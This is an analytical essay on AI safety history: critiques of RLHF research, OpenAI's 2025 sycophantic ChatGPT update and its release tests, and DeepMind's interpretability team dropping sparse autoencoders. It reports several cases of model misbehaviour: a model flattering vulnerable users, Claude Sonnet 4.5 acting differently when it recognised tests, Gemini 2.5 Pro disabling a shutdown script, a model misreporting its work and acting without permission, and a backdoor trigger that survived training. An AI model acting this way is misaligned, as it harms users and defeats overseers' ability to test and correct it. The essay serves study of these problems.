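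Some quantitative evidence suggests that safety and capability are hard to separate. In one comparison, models' scores on about half of the safety benchmarks, including some for human preferences, were highly correlated with their general ability. A company could therefore appear to make progress on safety just by building a more capable model. The correlation can't show, however, that safety researchers caused the gains in ability.

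Ngo's essay is a retrospective by a participant who saw many of these events. He is hard on himself, but he infers other people's motives and says he doesn't treat their stated reasons as authoritative. He withdrew his claim that Amodei was unwilling to hold back even a paper on how models improve with size, after readers showed him evidence that OpenAI had delayed the paper by about six months.

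Ngo's main complaint is that people who tend to bring about the opposite of their stated goals, a pattern he calls pessimization, can't be trusted with great power. He does not claim to know that faster progress has been bad for the world. *“Pessimization” is Just Ordinary Failure*, an earlier response to the concept, argues that ordinary causes of failure explain most cases of pessimization among activists.

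### Christiano's defence and the replies

Christiano still thinks the work was worth doing, mainly because researchers should try basic solutions before harder ones. Sceptics predicted that models would learn to mislead their raters, but researchers could study this problem far better once a system trained on ratings existed. Before then, any remedy they proposed would have been for a method nobody had tried. He also thought that if the safety community avoided all work that made AI useful, it would lack engineering experience when it needed it.

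He thinks the downsides were small because other developers would have adopted human feedback once it mattered commercially, and simpler techniques worked nearly as well. He guesses that his work on RLHF and early language models between 2017 and 2020 made powerful AI arrive a few days sooner.

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, and that ChatGPT had the effect of about $10 billion of extra investment in AI. Christiano replied that the underlying model had improved since GPT-3 and that ChatGPT succeeded largely because anyone could use it easily. He thought it would have done about as well if OpenAI had trained it only on examples of good conversations. When they compared figures, their views turned out to be closer than they had seemed. Christiano estimated that releasing ChatGPT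 sped up AI by one to four weeks, and Habryka estimated eight to sixteen.

Ngo sides with Habryka and cites the InstructGPT result as evidence. He mistakenly adds in brackets that the 175-billion-parameter model had already learned from sample answers, which would make the result a direct test of Christiano's claim. Ouyang and colleagues report that the small model beat the original GPT-3, so the comparison can't separate the effect of the rankings from that of the sample answers. In a more relevant comparison from their paper, InstructGPT won about 73% of the time against a baseline that appears to be the model trained only on sample answers. This suggests that the rankings improved the answers considerably, but it doesn't show how many users ChatGPT would have lost without them.

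Critics also point to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which apparently had no RLHF and gave some unhinged replies. But one commenter on Christiano's post thought Microsoft could have trained it much better with good examples, so its failure is weak evidence about human feedback.

Sam Marks leads an Anthropic team that works on scalable oversight, which means ways to supervise AI on tasks that people can't easily check. In a reply to Ngo, he argued that skipping simple methods is bad science. If researchers had gone straight to debate and it had worked, they would not have known whether the arguing helped or human judgements alone would have been enough. He accepted that alignment work speeds up commercial AI, and thought this was unavoidable because many of the most visible faults in AI products are alignment faults. He wanted Ngo to show that the harm outweighed the benefits, such as current models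 mostly not causing the havoc they could.

Ngo replied that many things had gone better than he expected, but mostly through luck, and that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise. Marks has an obvious interest in the answer, but his point about simple methods doesn't depend on who makes it, and he said a convincing version of Ngo's argument would make him substantially rethink his career.

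The dispute is partly about how to treat arguments that nobody can check. Ngo would presume that someone who appeals to what would otherwise have happened is rationalising, unless they have shown integrity elsewhere, for example by criticising an employer. Another reader objected that this rule would exclude too many plausible plans. The rule would make it harder for people to excuse work they wanted to do anyway. But applying it means judging an argument by who makes it, even though an employee who has never criticised an employer can be right.

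### Did the framing win because its predictions came true?

Even Ngo accepts part of the rival explanation. He says events have vindicated Christiano for taking seriously the possibility that known methods would lead to very capable AI, and for expecting more gradual progress than Yudkowsky did. Yudkowsky has acknowledged that he concentrated on a more interesting route to powerful AI and missed how quickly systems could improve through simple scaling. Researchers who moved towards Christiano's approach as language models improved were therefore responding to evidence.

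But that evidence was about how developers would build AI. The chatbots of 2022 could not show whether human feedback can align a system more capable than its raters. Ngo thinks people wrongly treated the success of Christiano's predictions as support for OpenAI's research and strategy.

Christiano's predictions about the research were less accurate. He expected debate and similar methods to start working with models about a hundredth the size they actually needed. This error underlies the argument against his work that he finds most compelling, which is that researchers could have waited for others to develop human feedback and meanwhile worked on approaches better suited to small models.

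One exchange in the comments on Ngo's essay makes it harder to see the history as a contest between principled theorists and careless engineers. A reader pointed out that Yudkowsky had liked OpenAI's follow-up work on summarising text. Yudkowsky explained that he was happy because the team had realised the method would break down if pushed too far, and had measured how much. Ngo found this surprising and said it moved him slightly towards thinking the work had been a reasonable bet that only looks bad in hindsight.

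The decision to pursue human feedback in 2017 doesn't look like resistance to new framings. Christiano had answers to the main objections, described the method's likely limits, and warned against assuming that progress on RLHF is progress on alignment. Resistance is more plausible in the years after ChatGPT. The companies then had larger models and far more money, yet Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, the "next thing" after human feedback never came. Marks's team shows that at least one company is still looking for it. To judge how hard the companies searched, we would need to know how much they spent on debate and similar methods once their models were good enough to use them.

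### What preference training leaves unsolved

RLHF depends on raters recognising a good answer and on the reward model representing their preferences accurately. Dung and Mai treat both as strong assumptions. The assumption about raters becomes less plausible as models take on work that raters can't check. It also fails when people reward flattery, as users did through their ratings in the 2025 ChatGPT update.

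Developers have partly replaced human raters with AI. A second model compares the answers using written principles, often called a constitution. This costs less and can cover harder tasks, but the two models may start as copies of each other, so they could share blind spots. Ngo believes that Anthropic now relies on AI assistance so heavily that it can't reliably tell whether its current models are deceiving it. A reader replied that Anthropic had found an internal sign of concealment in one of its models while the model was exploiting a security flaw. Another reader offered to bet, at nine to one, that people would later judge every technique of this period to be far from reliable at tracking deception.

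A bigger change is that many researchers have stopped looking for a single solution. According to Dung and Mai, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both now appeal to defence in depth, an idea from fields such as nuclear safety, in which several protections back one another up. Ten methods that each fail 10% of the time will all fail together only once in ten billion cases if their failures are independent, but 10% of the time if they always fail in the same cases. Even partial overlap can remove most of the benefit. If half of each method's failures had one shared cause, all ten would fail together about 5% of the time.

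Dung and Mai tentatively conclude that current alignment methods share many weaknesses. They cite an experiment in which RLHF and two other standard kinds of training, even in combination, failed to remove a hidden trigger that made a model misbehave. They argue that researchers should often prefer a method that fails in different circumstances from the others, even if it is less reliable on its own.

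Such a method may also be harder to adopt. AI feedback and tools that intervene inside a model fit easily into the usual training process. Scientist AI, one of the more distinctive proposals, would explain and predict without pursuing goals of its own. Dung and Mai say it needs substantial research before anyone knows whether it can fit into that process. A company that adds only methods that suit its existing training could therefore end up with many safety layers that fail together.

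Spizzirri (2026), in *The Specification Trap*, makes a more fundamental objection, which applies to written constitutions as well as human ratings. A person's choice between two answers doesn't reveal whether it came from a moral conviction or a passing whim. People's values also conflict in ways that no single scale can settle, and the meaning of a value can change once AI is in wide use. In Spizzirri's example, an assistant trained to ask for consent might learn to win users' trust because trusting users are easier to help. Those users might then agree to things they would otherwise have refused. The assistant would still be obtaining consent as its developers understood it, but that consent would no longer protect users.

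Developers could answer that they keep collecting new ratings and retraining their models. Spizzirri replies that more data wouldn't reveal the problem, because raters would still express their preferences in the old terms. That seems too strong, because people can notice a new kind of manipulation and change the instructions they give to raters. He gives reasons to expect trouble as systems become more autonomous, but doesn't estimate how soon or how often it will occur. He accepts that fixed targets are often good enough for limited tools under outside supervision. He wants autonomous systems to have values that keep developing through interaction with people, and says it is an open question whether anyone can build such a system.

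## OpenAI's sycophantic update of 2025: a known behaviour that did not count as a safety problem

In April 2025 OpenAI gave users' ratings a larger role in training, released the flattering version of ChatGPT mentioned earlier, and withdrew it within days. Researchers call it sycophancy when a model seeks a person's approval at the expense of the truth or the person's interests. OpenAI's published guidelines for its models, the Model Spec, already discouraged sycophancy, and OpenAI's staff had discussed the risk. But the company did not require models to pass a test for sycophancy before release.

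There are two detailed accounts of the update. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), published on 2 May, describes how the company trained and tested the update and decided to release it. *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times article, draws on interviews with more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. The accounts agree on the main events, but the employees described several things that OpenAI left out.

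### From release to rollback

OpenAI began releasing the update on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users soon complained of absurd praise. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects more worrying examples. In one, a user reported having stopped medication and hearing radio signals through the walls, and ChatGPT replied that it was proud of them. Late on Sunday OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that a model receives with every conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, which took about 24 hours.

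The update combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. OpenAI trains its models on a weighted mix of rewards, such as those for being correct, being safe and pleasing users. Its early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 0.8 on the main reward and 0.5 on user approval, while a flattering reply scores 0.6 and 0.9. If approval makes up 20% of the total reward, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.74 to 0.66. If approval makes up 40%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.72 to 0.68. Two changes that each add 20 percentage points to the weight of approval could each look harmless when tested alone but together make the model flatter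 users. OpenAI did evaluate the combined model before release, so it still had a chance to catch the problem.

### What could stop a release

OpenAI used four kinds of check.

| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Scores on fixed sets of prompts, including maths, coding and personality | Generally good |
| Expert testing, or "vibe checks" | How the model seemed to experienced staff who talked to it | Some testers felt it was "slightly off" |
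| Safety evaluations | Mostly direct harm by malicious users, and also replies about subjects such as suicide and health | Good enough to reach trials with users |
| A/B tests | Ratings, preferences and usage among a small group of users who received the new version | Users liked it |

OpenAI described only the safety evaluations as blocking, meaning a bad result could stop a launch. It also tested whether models deceived people or made up facts, but used those results more to track progress than to block launches. In this framing, the typical danger was a model helping someone who wanted to do harm, but a sycophantic model can hurt someone who means no harm and has asked for nothing forbidden.

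The same framing shaped what OpenAI looked for after release. According to Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the company's investigations team searched for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation, but not yet for signs of distress or self-harm.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying the wider problem. *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), a joint project with the MIT Media Lab, came out on 21 March, a month before the update. The researchers analysed survey answers from more than 4,000 users and followed 981 people for a month. On average, the heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had not yet made its research on emotional reliance part of its process for releasing models.

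OpenAI chose to rely on the model's good scores over what it called the "subjective flags" of its testers. The programmer Simon Willison considered this the company's biggest miss (Willison, 2025). The good scores from users were also weaker evidence than they looked, because OpenAI had trained the model partly to earn a thumbs-up and then counted thumbs-up ratings as a sign that it was ready. Users would probably have rated it highly whether it had become more helpful or only more flattering.

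OpenAI could have spent a few more days finding out what the testers had noticed without giving every tester a veto. Staff who dislike a new tone may often be wrong about whether it harms anyone, and OpenAI has not published how often such doubts are justified.

### What OpenAI's account leaves out

OpenAI wrote that sycophancy "wasn't explicitly flagged" in its hands-on testing. Three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had created a Slack channel to discuss this problem. Both statements could be true if the team discussed sycophancy without recording it as a formal objection. But a reader of OpenAI's report would conclude that the testers were only vaguely uneasy.

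The report also lists "usage patterns" as something A/B tests measure, but doesn't explain which patterns mattered. Four employees said that users of the new version were more likely to come back every day. By then, return rates had become an important measure for the product team. A chatbot would have a high return rate if people found it useful, but also if they found it hard to leave.

The biggest omission is that the version OpenAI restored, from March, was one of "the last couple of" updates that the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. OpenAI described the restored version's responses as "more balanced". Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the company didn't want to go back further and lose gains in maths, science and coding. OpenAI also adjusted the restored model's system prompt, though it later noted that such changes have a limited effect compared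 with retraining.

The withdrawn update was fully available for only about three days, so it can't account for most of the harm linked to ChatGPT's flattery. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with the chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not show that sycophancy caused each crisis, but if it contributed, the versions that stayed available longer probably did more damage than the one OpenAI apologised for.

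Some warnings dated back to 2020, when OpenAI's safety and policy staff debated Replika, an app that used the company's technology to provide artificial companions. Gretchen Krueger, who worked on policy research, thought it was risky to let vulnerable people depend on such a product, while some colleagues argued that adults should be free to use it. Krueger told the reporters that some of the later harm was "not only foreseeable, it was foreseen". OpenAI and Replika eventually stopped working together.

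These accounts have weaknesses too. Many employees spoke anonymously, and people remember warnings more clearly once they have come true. OpenAI wrote its report within a week of the rollback and may not have known everything by then. Neither account reveals who approved the release, what scores the company required or how the final discussion went. Georgetown Law asked for the first two in July 2025.

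### Which promises changed the framing

OpenAI promised several changes. Some were single-loop learning, and others were double-loop because they revised the company's goals or assumptions.

| Promised change | Kind of learning | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Test for sycophancy before release | Single-loop | It detects a fault that the Model Spec already named |
| Improve offline evaluations and A/B tests | Single-loop | The same kinds of check cover more behaviour |
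| Let volunteers try some models early | Single-loop | OpenAI gets more feedback but can use it as before |
| Announce even subtle updates and their known limitations | Single-loop | Users learn more, but the standard for release stays the same |
| Give hands-on testing more weight | Double-loop | Judgements without a score count as evidence |
| Allow behaviour problems to block a launch, even if metrics look good | Double-loop | It changes both what counts as a safety problem and what proof is necessary |
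| Make personal advice a more meaningful part of safety work | Double-loop | Ordinary, well-meaning use becomes a possible source of harm |

One earlier promise is harder to classify. In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, a shorter post from the week of the rollback, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This changes what the model is trained for, but it may not address dependence, because a user who depends on a chatbot may be satisfied with it for years.

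A sycophancy test would probably have caught the April update. The new rule about launches goes further because it also covers faults that nobody has written a test for. But it is harder for outsiders to verify, because they can read a published score but can't see whether managers took a tester's unease seriously.

### What happened to sycophancy and emotional reliance

OpenAI kept its most specific promise within about three months. Its *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the safety report for the model it released in August, gives sycophancy scores for responses to realistic conversations. The score, where lower is better, fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early trials with real users, sycophantic replies fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying ones.

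OpenAI had also used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. This is a sensible way to reduce sycophancy, but it repeats part of the April problem, since a model can learn to score well without becoming less sycophantic. *GPT-5s Are Alive*, a commentary on the release, accepts that the improvement was large but warns that training against obvious flattery may eventually teach models to flatter in ways that users don't notice.

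OpenAI's safety reports for GPT-5.1, GPT-5.3 Instant and the August 2026 version of GPT-5.6 contain no sycophancy score. The company may still run the test, and an announcement quoted in Thurrott's *OpenAI Updates GPT-5.5 Instant for Response Style and Quality* claims an improvement in sycophancy. But without published scores, nobody outside OpenAI can compare these models' sycophancy with GPT-5's.

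OpenAI took longer to add emotional reliance to its standard safety review. When it released GPT-5 in August 2025, it said that emotional dependency was hard to measure and appeared to be rare, and it had no benchmark to publish. In October it added the tests described earlier to the review and ran them on the August model. On the new mental health test, which covers delusions, psychosis and mania, only 27% of that model's replies were acceptable, compared with 93% for the October version. The older model's low score was partly due to OpenAI building the tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. But the company had released GPT-5 without knowing how it would do on those tests.

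In March 2026 OpenAI added tests in which a simulated user holds a long conversation with the model and reacts to its answers. Graders check every reply instead of only the last one. These tests better reflect how a person might be drawn in over time, but they still score only the model's replies.

### Whether bad results stopped launches

Since October 2025, OpenAI has released several everyday chat models that did worse than their predecessors on these tests.

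| Release | What got worse | OpenAI's evidence in favour of the model |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant, November 2025 | Mental health and emotional reliance, slightly | It still did better than the August 2025 model |
| GPT-5.3 Instant, March 2026 | Self-harm, in both fixed and simulated conversations | Online trials showed no increase in bad replies about self-harm |
| GPT-5.5 Instant, May 2026 | Emotional reliance, but not by a statistically significant amount | Online trials showed no increase in bad replies |
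| GPT-5.6 Sol, August 2026 | Self-harm in simulated conversations, by a significant amount | Online trials showed no increase in bad replies |

The August case is the clearest. In OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), the share of acceptable replies in simulated conversations about self-harm falls from 96.7% to 90.1%, which means that unacceptable replies tripled, from 3.3% to 9.9%. OpenAI released the model anyway and said it would investigate why the simulations and the online trials gave different results. OpenAI's *GPT-5.3 Instant System Card* (2026) and *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) give much the same explanation.

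Online trials can easily miss a rare harm. Suppose that one conversation in 10,000 normally goes badly and that a trial covers 50,000 conversations. OpenAI should expect five bad ones, or ten if the new model doubles that rate. Finding seven would be about equally likely in either case. OpenAI warns in its *GPT-5.1 Instant and GPT-5.1 Thinking System Card Addendum* (2025) that such measurements have wide error bars because bad replies are rare and the trials are small.

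OpenAI still had a reasonable case for these releases. It designed the simulations to be harder than normal use, and the August 2026 model did better on self-harm than every version before June, including one that scored 0.852 in May. A company that accepted no decline on any test might never release anything. However, OpenAI's reports on these chat models compare each one with its predecessor without stating a score for emotional reliance or self-harm at which it would hold a model back.

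In September 2026 a behaviour problem did stop a launch. OpenAI abandoned GPT-6.1 Astra weeks before its planned release, according to *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026). The model was more deceptive than its predecessor about what it had and hadn't done, and it pushed ahead with tasks without asking permission. In early 2025 OpenAI tracked deception but didn't usually let it block a launch, so this is a change in what counts as a safety problem.

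It is less clear that the promise of May 2025 caused the change. In July 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.6 even though it was more inclined than GPT-5.5 to go beyond what users intended. By September, after a security incident involving its models, the company had introduced alignment tests that a model had to pass before staff could use it widely, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) adds that OpenAI had recently disclosed cases of AI agents entering government websites without authorisation, and that AI executives were to meet President Trump the day after the announcement.

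GPT-6.1 Astra also did badly on its tests, so its case doesn't show what OpenAI would do if the scores were good and only the testers were worried. That was the situation in April 2025, and no public case since then matches it. Outsiders might not hear of one, because a company has little reason to announce that it fixed a model before release.

Outside tests of OpenAI's models have had mixed results. In October 2025 the non-profit group Common Sense Media and psychiatrists at Stanford found GPT-5 safer than GPT-4o, though it still missed harmful patterns that developed over long conversations. A year later, *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported that the same group had found failures in five key areas of the teenagers' version. The month before, OpenAI's own tests for users under 18 had shown improvement in all six categories. A model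 can improve on its developer's tests and still fail someone else's, especially if the tests measure different things.

### Resistance, a missing test or pressure to ship

OpenAI's report presents the failure mainly as a gap in measurement. Several facts support this: the company had already said that it didn't want sycophantic models, employees said they were working on a test, and the scores improved once OpenAI trained against the behaviour. But companies could already measure sycophancy. Anthropic had developed a test for it in 2022, although that test might have missed the particular style of the April update. OpenAI lacked a test because it had not made low sycophancy a condition of release.

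This makes resistance more plausible, at least for the years before the update. People who could have acted on the evidence had access to it, which meets the first part of the test for resistance. The company also applied an uneven standard in its decision, discounting the testers' judgement as subjective while trusting the users' approval, which was just as subjective and differed mainly in being easy to count. Habit and incentives seem to explain that choice better than an argument does.

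Other facts count against a strong version of this reading. No published evidence shows that anybody at OpenAI argued in April 2025 that sycophancy should stay outside safety, and the company publicly accepted a wider definition within a week of the rollback. An organisation determined to defend its framing would not have accepted a wider one that quickly. The employees who defended Replika in 2020 also appealed to adults' freedom, and people can hold that view without a commercial motive.

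The evidence for pressure to ship is mostly about OpenAI in general. Georgetown Law lists a report that the company had cut the time and resources for safety testing two weeks before the update, and notes that it had launched other products before publishing their safety reports. This doesn't show that anyone rushed the April release, and all four kinds of check took place. Commercial pressure probably mattered more by affecting which measures OpenAI chose. If a product team judges its work by how many people come back, a more flattering model looks like progress even when nobody is rushing.

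The commercial pressure continued after OpenAI had widened its definition of safety. In October 2025 Nick Turley, who runs ChatGPT, told all employees that the new, safer version wasn't connecting with users, and linked to a memo with a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In November OpenAI released GPT-5.1 Instant, which it described as more conversational and which did slightly worse on emotional reliance. The order of events doesn't prove that the target caused the decline. But OpenAI already tested for emotional reliance and treated it as part of safety, so commercial pressure explains the release better than a missing test or resistance to the wider framing.

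## Google DeepMind's interpretability team: a research group that changed its own question

Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team changed direction after its main research method performed worse than much simpler ones in experiments. It did so without a public failure, unlike OpenAI, which revised its safety tests after users complained in public. In December 2025, the team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) that it had stopped trying to fully reverse-engineer neural networks and would instead work on whichever safety problems best suited its members' skills.

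### The original aim

Developers don't write a neural network's instructions by hand, but use training to adjust billions of numbers until the network's outputs are good. The result can work well without anyone knowing how. Reverse-engineering a network means finding out what those numbers compute, much as a programmer might reconstruct a program's design from its machine code. If researchers could do this completely, they could check a model for plans to deceive people even when everything it wrote looked harmless.

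An early obstacle was superposition, in which a network seems to pack unrelated features into the same neurons. Cammarata (*Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, 2026) recalls the most famous example, a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. Olah (*Interpretability Dreams*, 2023) describes resolving superposition as the foundation for everything else the field hoped to do.

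### What a sparse autoencoder does

When a language model processes a word, each of its layers produces a list of thousands of numbers, called an activation. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites this list as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Some of DeepMind's dictionaries had about 131,000 features.

1. The encoder reads the activation x and gives each feature a strength fᵢ. It sets most strengths to zero.
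2. The decoder multiplies each strength by that feature's direction dᵢ, which is a list of numbers as long as the activation. It adds up the results to get a reconstruction, x̂ = f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …
3. Training adjusts both parts to make ‖x − x̂‖² + λk as small as possible. The first term is the reconstruction error, k is the number of features with a strength above zero, and λ sets the penalty for each one.

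Suppose an activation has two numbers, (2.1, 3.9), and the dictionary contains the features A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1) and C = (1, 2). The autoencoder can reproduce the activation exactly as 2.1A + 3.9B, or approximately as 2C, which gives (2, 4) and a squared error of 0.02. If the penalty λ for each feature used is 0.1, the loss is 0.2 for the exact version and 0.12 for the approximate one, so training favours C. The dictionary can hold more features than the activation has numbers, which is how the method is supposed to undo superposition.

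Researchers hoped that the features would match the model's own concepts, although the formula doesn't require a feature to mean anything to a person. Many features did seem to have a clear meaning. If an autoencoder could reproduce every activation perfectly from a few such features, the team would have a readable description of what the model was computing. Lower error at the same sparsity therefore looked like progress, and the team designed new autoencoders that achieved it.

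Nobody knew how much it helped to reduce an error that remained substantial. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (Nanda, 2025), the team's leader says he doesn't think he learned much in the first half of 2024, when the team was improving these numbers. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, a 2026 conference paper, later showed how misleading such numbers can be. Its experiment used artificial data, so the researchers knew the true features. Three of the four leading designs captured about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of those features.

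Average interpretability scores could also mislead. Researchers commonly had a language model explain each feature, tested how well the explanation predicted the feature's activity, and averaged the results. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2025), who worked on the DeepMind team, describe an extreme case in which most features could each stand for one particular pair of words and score very well, while a small group that nobody could interpret did the rest of the reconstruction.

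### A test on harmful requests

The team began to ask what people could do with sparse autoencoders. To find out, it used proxy tasks, measurable tasks chosen because success should indicate progress on the real goal. Smith and colleagues chose to detect harmful requests from a model's activations, including requests with jailbreaks (prompts written to get around a model's safeguards).

The team compared two kinds of probe, or simple classifier. A linear probe multiplies every number in the activation by a weight and adds up the results. The other kind could use only a few of the autoencoder's features. The researchers expected the linear probe to do at least as well on familiar data. But they thought it might rely on accidental patterns, and that a probe using a few meaningful features would do better on new data.

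The team trained the probes on 4,046 requests to Gemma 2 9B, one of Google's open models, and tested them on 3,850 requests of other kinds. These included unfamiliar jailbreaks and requests that only looked harmful, such as an instruction to repeat a dangerous question in capital letters. Each probe's score was the probability that it would rate a random harmful request above a random harmless one, so guessing would score 0.5.

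The linear probe scored 1.0 on familiar requests and 0.999 on new ones. A probe with one autoencoder feature could not even fit the training data. A probe with about 20 features was nearly perfect on familiar requests but distinctly worse on new ones, the opposite of what the researchers had predicted. Training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap.

Another comparison showed that the autoencoder had discarded information that mattered mostly for unfamiliar requests, which was not apparent from the reconstruction error. When a linear probe used the autoencoder's reconstruction instead of the original activation, its performance fell by only 0.002 on familiar requests but by 0.048 on new ones.

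The test disadvantaged autoencoders in some respects. No method could do noticeably better than 0.999, so autoencoders could at best have tied. The researchers had also used an autoencoder to discover that only the harmless training examples contained questions. They removed this clue, and doing so probably helped the linear probe as well. A linear probe also needs labelled examples, which were easy to get for harmful requests.

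Commenting on the results, Sam Marks of Anthropic argued that interpretability is most valuable where nobody can collect such examples. For instance, it might be hard to find data that distinguishes a model reporting what it believes from one reporting what its user believes. Another commenter doubted that such data would often be out of reach if developers worked as hard on it as they did on interpretability. Marks had tried to demonstrate his idea by removing a model's reliance on gender without gender labels, but he acknowledged that simply deleting certain words also worked well.

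Smith and colleagues said their result alone would not have changed their priorities. But other researchers had found similar problems when they used autoencoders to steer models or remove knowledge from them. Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* that simple methods could match several apparent advantages of autoencoders, though this evidence was not fully independent because Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda contributed to both studies. The overall pattern concerned the team most, because if autoencoders were a major advance, researchers should not have found it so hard to identify useful tasks on which the technique outperformed other methods.

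In March 2025 the team reduced its work on improving autoencoders but kept using them to discover things nobody had thought to look for. For example, autoencoders had helped researchers find that a model represents whether it knows facts about a particular person or place.

### The new rules

The December announcement went further and set out how the team would choose and run its projects.

1. State a goal that would help people prepare for artificial general intelligence (AGI), such as stopping models from behaving differently when they recognise a test.
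2. Choose a proxy task that researchers can study on current models. They should ask whether success would really convince them that they were closer to the goal.
3. Set a time limit on open-ended exploration, ideally two weeks. Researchers then look for a proxy task that confirms what they found, and usually try something else if they can't find one.
4. Try the simplest methods first, such as changing the prompt or reading the model's written reasoning. Develop a new method only if these fail.

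The team's main example came from Anthropic, where Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of alignment tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. Researchers calculated the difference between the model's activations on a single pair of contrasting prompts and subtracted it while the model ran. The model then misbehaved about 8% of the time. Autoencoders did no better than this simple subtraction. The subtraction itself might have caused some of the misbehaviour, though Nanda and colleagues think this unlikely.

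The example supports the fourth rule better than the second. Jack Lindsey's team at Anthropic did the work, and Nanda and colleagues report that Lindsey finds objective tasks useful as a final check but not particularly helpful during the research. They think his team's unusual record justifies looser rules, but advise most researchers to be stricter.

The DeepMind team also studied a case of its own, in which Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down. This looked like an attempt to preserve itself. The researchers explained the behaviour without looking inside the model. They read its reasoning and found that it was trying to follow two conflicting instructions, to finish its tasks and to allow the shutdown. When they told it that the shutdown took priority, it always complied.

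### A new method or a new problem?

In March 2025 the team decided to change its method, after comparisons that used a new measure. The December announcement changed more of the framing, judging by the four parts introduced at the start.

| | Earlier framing | New framing |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | AGI goes badly | AGI goes badly |
| Cause the team addresses | Nobody understands what a network computes | Particular gaps in safety work, such as tests that models can recognise |
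| Remedy | Explain the network as completely as possible | Use whatever works, with or without the model's internals |
| Measure of progress | Reconstruction error at a given sparsity | Success on proxy tasks |

The team reframed its own research problem, but not AI safety as a whole, because the harm it was trying to prevent stayed the same. It changed its definition of success as well as its method. It used to regard a complete explanation of a network as success. Now it counts a project as successful if it stops a model from recognising tests, even if nobody can explain exactly why the technique works.

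The team's stated goal did not change much. Nanda and colleagues write that they had always hoped to help AGI go well, but had in practice focused on general understanding. Asked by themselves whether they were giving up, they answered "Maybe?" about complete reverse-engineering, but no about the goal behind it.

### Gao's case for full understanding

Four days after the announcement, Leo Gao, an interpretability researcher at OpenAI, defended the original aim in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025), speaking for himself and not for OpenAI's team. He compares partial methods to debugging a program by printing a few values at a time, which gives the programmer small clues that can easily add up to a false picture. A proper debugger reveals many wrong assumptions at once. Gao also argues that people who know why a safety method works have a better chance of predicting when it will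 fail on a very different system.

Gao denies that ambitious research lacks feedback. Researchers can propose a circuit, the part of a network they think produces a behaviour, and test it by replacing everything outside it with average values. If the behaviour survives, the circuit is sufficient to produce it. In a 2022 paper, researchers explained one simple behaviour with more than two dozen components of 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels. Gao and his colleagues have since explained behaviours of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen channels and neurons.

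They did this by training new models that were easier to interpret, and Gao accepts that the technique can't scale to the most capable models. He hopes an interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's small model from 2018, will teach researchers how to build an interpretable GPT-2. This is progress, but it does not yet show that anyone can explain a model people use.

One reader replied that no person could hold all the detail of a large AI system in mind, and that answering even a single question with certainty would require ruling out hidden structure everywhere else in the network. If Gao would settle for well-supported answers, the reader saw little reason to call his approach ambitious rather than pragmatic. Nanda and colleagues don't want ambitious work to stop, but they want people to judge it by its results on tasks.

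Another reader pointed out a limit to the pragmatic approach. If developers find a warning sign inside a model and train the model until the sign disappears, they may only have taught it to hide the sign. With a deeper understanding, they might be able to correct the cause. The importance of this objection depends partly on how soon dangerous systems arrive. The DeepMind team wants its work to pay off within about ten years and gives particular weight to the next two to five, which leaves little time to extend that understanding from GPT-1 to current models.

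### Whether planning for impact prevents discovery

A commenter on the announcement objected to choosing research by its expected impact. The commenter argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, especially before developing them, and might never have started if they had considered only plans that would work within ten years. The interpretability researcher David Bau also used a historical example in his reply to the team, comparing the field's situation with that of seventeenth-century Venetian glassmakers (*In Defense of Curiosity*, 2025).

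Nanda and colleagues concede that undirected research might produce the most important discoveries, and say that members of their team disagree about how much of it there should be. But they think interpretability researchers already do too much of it because they enjoy it. They describe the two-week limit as a point at which researchers must decide whether to continue, so that they don't keep going by default.

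Neither side has good evidence about the right balance. Newton and Darwin show that curiosity can lead to important discoveries, but people remember few of the curious researchers who found nothing. The team's belief that the field has too much undirected work is an impression, and the team admits that it can't easily tell whether too many researchers are working on ambitious reverse-engineering.

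### Whether the outcome was foreseeable

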